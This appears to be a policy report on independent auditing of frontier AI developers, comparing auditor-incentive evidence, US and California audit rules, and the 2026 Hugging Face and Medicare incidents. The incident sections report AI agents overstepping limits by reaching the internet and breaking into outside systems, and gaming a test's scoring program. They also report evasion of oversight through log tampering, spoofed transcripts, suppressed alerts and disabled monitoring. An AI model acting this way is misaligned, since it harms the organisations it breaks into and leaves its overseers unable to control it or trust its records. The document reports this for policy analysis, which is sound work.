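The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. For about half of 473 plants, selected at random, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

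Among the plants that still chose and paid their own auditors, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful only under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their character.

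The plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to expect penalties. More truthful audits therefore worked partly because a regulator could act on them.

The trial is strong evidence that an auditor whom the client chooses and pays may hide violations. It does not show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers made them at the same time. The auditors were also reporting a quantity that a second technician could measure again. An overseer of AI audits could repeat a test or compare an auditor's report with the developer's logs, but could not check by measurement whether a limit of 150 expert answers about pathogens is too high.

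Random rechecks also work less well when there are few audits. Suppose an overseer rechecks 20% of reports and always notices a false one. An auditor who falsifies five reports has a 67% chance of getting caught, compared with 20% for an auditor who falsifies one. Because there are so few frontier developers, an overseer could recheck part of every audit instead.

### New York City's hiring algorithms

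Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found that 18 employers (4.6%) had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about the tools.

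The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer has almost complete discretion to decide whether its tool does so. Someone who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The published reports may also be unusually favourable, since an employer with a bad result could stop using the tool or decide that the law did not apply. Rules on auditors' independence do little if the client can avoid the audit. Developers have less room to exempt themselves from frontier laws with a compute threshold, if somebody can verify the compute figure, but more under the White House accord, which carries no penalties.

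### Enron and the regulator of auditors

Enron, an American energy company that had hidden debts from investors, collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. An auditor who challenged Enron's accounts would have risked losing both fees.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the firms that audit public companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can punish them. The act also stops auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and makes senior audit staff wait a year before taking a top finance job at a client. Independent directors must choose the auditor, though the company still pays for the audit.

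The PCAOB's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board concentrates on risky audits, so these rates don't represent all audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But the inspections show that an inspector can find many problems in an auditor's files that a reader of the published opinion would miss.

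The rule against selling other services applies directly to AI. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on evaluators' independence. One of their minimum conditions was that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture appears not to meet this condition, though its size gives its independence some protection, because losing Anthropic would hurt it less than losing a main client would hurt a small specialist.

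AI auditors would be harder to punish than accounting firms. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl argues that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. He notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000. AI has even fewer qualified auditors, so a regulator that closed one might leave a developer with nobody to hire.

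### Remedies and the two American texts

The table compares the July text of the FRONTIER Act with California's AB 1405, using Mondaq's summary of the California law.

| Remedy | What it would improve | FRONTIER Act | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assignment by a third party** | Developers could not shop for a lenient auditor | No; the developer hires its own | No; the client hires its own |
| **Pooled fees** | A harsh report would not cost the auditor its fee | No; the developer contracts directly | No; the client contracts directly |
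| **Cooling-off period** | Auditors would not judge recent colleagues or please a future employer | A general independence test for licensed IVOs | 12 months for people who were responsible for the matter under audit |
| **Licensing** | Unqualified firms could not do the work | For adequacy assessments, not for compliance audits | Registration, compulsory from 2029 |
| **Auditor of auditors** | Someone would check careless or lenient work | Partly; the Under Secretary can revoke licences | Partly; a state agency can investigate and remove auditors from the registry |

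Both texts let the company choose and pay its auditors, although the evidence from Gujarat for changing this is stronger than the evidence for the other remedies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a competitor if an agency refused the top rating. Assigning auditors at random would prevent this, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that supporters of IVOs expect to improve testing. An assigning body could preserve some competition by giving more work to auditors whose findings are confirmed when others recheck them.

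Even Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly for now, says that the money should eventually come from a pool or from governments. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, which a company could withdraw after a bad report. However, pooled money would not have given SecureBio the 16 business days it lacked. Auditors also need a legal right to enough time and access, which the FRONTIER Act would partly provide.

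Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. AB 1405's 12-month rule covers only people who come from the developer, so it doesn't address the risk that Sarbanes-Oxley did, which is that an auditor may hope the developer will hire them next year. Longer waiting periods would make specialists even scarcer, so a sensible rule would apply mainly to those who lead audits or sign reports.

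AB 1405 also bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or having a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A regulator will have to decide when ordinary fees create such an interest, for example if an auditor earns 60% of its revenue from one developer. The law covers only audits of controls that companies need in order to comply with state law, so some voluntary evaluations could fall outside it.

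### Who controls publication

Anthropic and OpenAI both favour public reports but keep some control over the contents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for how embedded evaluators should report what they find.

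OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has a similar rule on unfavourable findings. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects the conclusion. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

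These terms are better than those of a pilot review that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, carried out at OpenAI in July and August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The evaluators expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

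Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, ran its pathogen test three times and kept only the best result. The logs of the other two runs are missing, and Larkfield won't confirm the story. Under terms like Apollo's, the public would learn that Larkfield had declined to confirm something, but not what. Such terms protect Larkfield against rumours, but they also give it the most control over evidence that it failed to record or has deleted.

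An unredacted report could teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, therefore went too far when he told Krywko that a company reserving the right to redact has already failed on safety. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards objects more persuasively that companies will base redactions on politics and commerce. "Proprietary" is the most worrying category because it could cover almost anything about an unreleased model.

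A columnist in the Financial Express proposes that an independent security expert decide what to withhold. The public version would still contain the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and a note of any material disagreement. The developer could correct factual errors but not veto wording. This would be a good default for any audit law, and it could apply to voluntary agreements immediately.

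### Conditions beyond the auditor's contract

Third-party assessment can reduce conflicts of interest compared with internal review, but only if it is carefully designed, according to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. CDT also has guidelines for policymakers, which, according to Jefferson Public Radio, call for assessors with a wide range of expertise, including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. Under the guidelines, assessors should also examine incentives inside the company, such as whether it rewards managers more for releasing a model on time than for delaying an unsafe one.

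CDT warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Matt O'Shaughnessy adds that assessors then find it harder to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. But in a voluntary audit, the company can stop cooperating when the questions become awkward. A law could set minimum terms for time, access and publication and let assessors choose their methods.

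Even an independent auditor cannot make a company fix problems. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), says that outside testers need "a complementary suite of tools" to change companies' behaviour (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)). CDT also warns of "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors, and notes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk. An independent auditor can still miss discrimination if the audit doesn't cover it.

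### Who can do the work, and who pays

There is no official count of qualified auditors. In December 2023, Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* found only a handful of reputable firms auditing AI of any kind, and in October 2026 CNBC also described the specialists on frontier models as a handful. At least eight private organisations assessed OpenAI's or Anthropic's models or safeguards in 2026, or agreed to do so: METR, Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire, Redwood, SecureBio, Irregular and Accenture. Most of them specialise in a few risks or methods, so not all eight could audit a whole company. California's registry, due to open in 2027, may provide a better count.

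Most of the specialist groups are non-profits. METR is funded by donations, and Anthropic has discussed having METR take part in embedded evaluation at its own expense. Donations can raise doubts too. According to The Straits Times, some critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. A group with other work to do can more easily refuse bad terms. In a discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten the group's existence.

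Costs are also rising. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that testing models against unpublished software flaws would require buying some, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten flaws could cost $1 million before testing began. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training, which would keep scarce specialists at each developer for months instead of days.

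## What the incidents of 2026 show about reporting and enforcement

The two incidents of 2026 with the fullest public record of who knew what, and when, both involved AI agents that OpenAI was running internally. In June, one agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, several hundred agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Engadget, Anthropic said that its Claude models had also got into the systems of three outside organisations, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* mentions a similar case at Meta.

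### Eight weeks from the first sign to the public

Most of the Hugging Face timeline comes from two accounts that OpenAI published on 26 August: *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | What happened | Who knew or heard |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | An agent exchanges messages with other agents and reaches the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
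| **27 June** | An alert leads staff to agents using an improvised message board during a cybersecurity test | On-call staff, who advise that the test can continue |
| **5 July** | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents cause an outage | Incident responders |
| **6 July** | OpenAI reports a software flaw that the agents had found | JFrog, which makes the software |
| **7 July** | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI staff |
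| **11–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | The public |
| **17 July** | OpenAI asks whether the break-in affected its own data | Hugging Face |
| **20 July** | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | Hugging Face |
| **21 July** | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

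By 27 June, some OpenAI staff knew that agents in a cybersecurity test were passing each other messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board when they dealt with an outage a week later. The company fixed several weaknesses and restarted the tests, and within a day agents had built a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

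OpenAI then needed help from Hugging Face, the victim, to discover its own role. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes this detail from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

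In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the announcement did not mention the warnings in May and June. OpenAI also called one of the models "pre-release", but explained a week later that this model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

### Twelve weeks before Australia's government heard

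The Australian record depends less on OpenAI, because a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct the events. The dates below are in Australian time, except for the first, which was already 19 June in Australia.

| Date | What happened | Who knew or heard |
|---|---|---|
| **18 June** | An agent researching medical spending enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | Nobody |
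| **By 12 August** | OpenAI records the incident after reviewing billions of agent runs | OpenAI's security team |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public | Nobody at the agency yet |
| **11 September** | Staff find the email almost 36 hours later | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| **15 September** | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
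| **19 September** | A minister's staff pass on the news | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| **24 September** | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident in New York, where it is still 23 September | The public |

OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the incident and then at least 29 more to tell the agency. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the incident at the time.

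The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Albanese still complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Marles called the agent's contacts with three other Australian websites "entirely normal", but the tabled documents show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

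The government had its own reasons to delay disclosure. Services Australia's head of information security wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Some delay was reasonable, because he was still checking whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. But a victim may also want to avoid embarrassment, so a law that requires a developer to notify only the victim may not lead to public disclosure.

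### Whether a report was due

The table gives the reporting deadline under each rule, assuming that the incident counted under that rule and that the reporting period began when OpenAI made the connection on 20 July or recorded the Medicare incident on 12 August.

| Rule | Who would receive the report | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | California's Office of Emergency Services | 4 August | 27 August |
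| **EU Code of Practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach** | The European Commission's AI Office | 25 July | 17 August |
| **FRONTIER Act, if it had been law** | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 23 July | 15 August |

California law appears not to have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI lost control of its agents there, but SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

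Snow's answer is least certain for the law's remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents evaded OpenAI's network controls, and outside investigators later found that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. The investigators published this 16 days after Snow spoke, so he may not have known about it. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a test's scoring program, not the people supervising them. The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

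A later discovery might fit this category better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so deceptively and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, OpenAI may have owed the state a report. The law keeps these reports confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI sent one.

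OpenAI has signed the EU's Code, but whether the AI Act covers internal tests is unsettled. The Act's research exemption might apply to the prototype that did most of the damage. The exemption is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the break-in. That model was already on sale, although OpenAI was testing it with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI reported incidents to the Commission, but whether it met the Code's deadline is not public.

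The Medicare incident matches none of California's categories, and it was probably too minor and too remote from Europe to count under the Code. Australia had no law that required OpenAI to report it. A government review published on 10 November concluded that the agent had not broken any current law.

### What OpenAI volunteered

As California interprets SB 53, the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI still published its announcement, several updates and a 37-page technical report. It also gave outside investigators access to its records and told Services Australia about an incident that the agency had not noticed.

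The Hugging Face announcement is weak evidence that companies will disclose problems voluntarily. The victim had already told the public about the attack and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so silence would have been risky. The Medicare incident is a better test because nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about it. OpenAI reported the incident and offered to share its evidence, but it waited about a month and wrote to a public inbox.

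By 18 September OpenAI had set itself deadlines for publicly reporting such incidents. According to news reports cited in an Australian official's email, it would report an incident within six business days if it was ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needed a minor investigation. These deadlines are an improvement, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready and can change the policy at any time.

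### What METR and Redwood added

OpenAI also asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved, separately from their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

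About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators also corrected the explanation of the agents' motive. In July OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to a test. But Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, says that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat. OpenAI agreed in August and added that the effort was pointless, because its scoring program did not check how the agents had obtained their answers. This affects the remedy, since hiding the answers better would not stop agents that already have them.

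noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the agent transcripts METR examined were spoofed. An official who asked a developer only for its transcripts could therefore be misled even if the developer handed over all of them.

OpenAI's redactions seem to have mattered little, because the investigators say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The investigation's scope was a greater limitation. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July, while Redwood Research (2026) gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the first signs in May and OpenAI's response from 19 July.

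The investigators were also studying the agents, not the managers, so their work cannot show why a warning on 27 June did not reach the leaders who restarted the tests ten days later. The only public explanation is OpenAI's. METR has called for independent investigations of root causes, including whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects these investigations to require deep access and take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

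### What a penalty would cost

Suppose a developer called Fernhill has an annual turnover of $20 billion and breaks a reporting rule. The table shows the most it could have to pay.

| Law | Maximum penalty | For Fernhill |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | $600 million |
| **FRONTIER Act, if enacted** | $1 million per violation for each day | $365 million for one violation lasting a year |
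| **SB 53** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one missed report |

The law firm O'Melveny notes that only California's Attorney General can seek the SB 53 penalty. A million dollars is 0.005% of Fernhill's annual turnover, and the company takes in that much every 26 minutes. A court might treat each day of silence as a new violation, but SB 53, unlike the federal bill, does not provide for this.

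The fine for a late report would probably be lower than these maximums. Suppose Fernhill waited from 12 August to 10 September to report an incident, as OpenAI did with Medicare, and the incident was reportable under all three laws. Under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, the report would be 26 days late and the fine could reach $26 million. The EU's maximum would still be $600 million, but the Commission would probably reserve such a fine for something much worse than a late report about a minor incident.

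A daily penalty gives a company a reason to report even after it has missed the deadline, because the penalty grows each day. SB 53's penalty gives it much less reason to do so, unless the court imposes more of the million-dollar maximum for a longer delay. Any reporting penalty has little effect if the company never finds the incident. A developer that kept poor logs would have less to report than one that reviewed billions of runs, so a reporting duty works properly only alongside a duty to monitor.

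### Enforcement by December 2026

The most important American case relies on older laws. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A public nuisance is conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

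The complaint says that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta had also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. His office says the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed the case.

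Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which would come to $200,000 per defendant if a court counted 80 violations. The other remedies could matter much more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the lawsuit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring and secure test environments. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, though those profits may be hard to calculate for a research model that OpenAI never sold.

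Other states are acting too. In June Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally for negligence, defective products and deceptive practices, among other claims, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). By the time Bonta filed his case, at least eight states had sued over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. A coalition of attorneys general has also demanded answers about the Hugging Face break-in. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as "released" by OpenAI. This conflicts with the company's account, so some basic facts are still uncertain.

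It is harder to tell whether California is enforcing SB 53 itself. In February a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, but OpenAI disputes the claim. The Attorney General's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. At the federal level, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

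In Australia, OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 18 September, an official briefing had said the breach was "low impact" and had no regulatory implications. Less than eight weeks later, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including a new AI safety regulator and reporting deadlines. Companies that report in time would get some protection from penalties.

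The government will also consider six duties for developers, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays reporting by The Guardian:

- maintain security controls throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- report incidents quickly
- allow independent evaluation
- publish safety frameworks
- adapt to new standards and rules.

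Officials are also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Legislation on these plans is due in 2027. By early December, neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the Medicare incident had led to a publicly reported fine.

### How each position can explain the year

People who think existing law is enough can point out that Bonta did not need an AI-specific law to sue. General laws on nuisance and unfair competition may cover a break-in that SB 53's reporting rule missed. This argument will be much stronger if the state wins. The Australian review is evidence against the argument, because an agent got past a government website's restrictions without breaking any current law.

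Supporters of disclosure can say that California simply defined incidents too narrowly. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to applying the California approach, Scott Singer and colleagues point out that some once-hypothetical risks are now documented. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would cover break-ins by models still in training or testing. In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they support mandatory incident reporting, according to the Romanian news report *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*.

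A wider definition would have required a report on the Hugging Face attack, but probably too late to prevent it. The best chance to prevent it was after the alert of 27 June, when no other company's confidential information seemed to be at stake. Even if that alert had counted as an incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the break-in was already under way. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June. A report could have helped only if the law had covered near misses, set a short deadline and sent the report to someone able to tell OpenAI to stop the test.

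METR and Redwood's work supports independent audits, since three outsiders took only six days to correct an important part of OpenAI's first account. It also shows that an audit's usefulness depends heavily on its terms. An annual audit could easily have missed events that developed between May and July, and OpenAI chose which dates the outsiders examined. In September, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked developers to negotiate a joint agreement on pacing that third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They wanted the agreement alongside legislation because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

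The incidents of 2026 are the best argument supporters of a public authority have for giving it powers to investigate. Bonta can ask a court to enforce his demand for information, and the European Commission can fine a company that gives it misleading answers, whereas METR and Redwood had to accept OpenAI's dates. The case for approving models before release is weaker, since OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that led the Hugging Face attack. An authority also needs people ready to receive warnings. OpenAI's email about Medicare went unread for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute.
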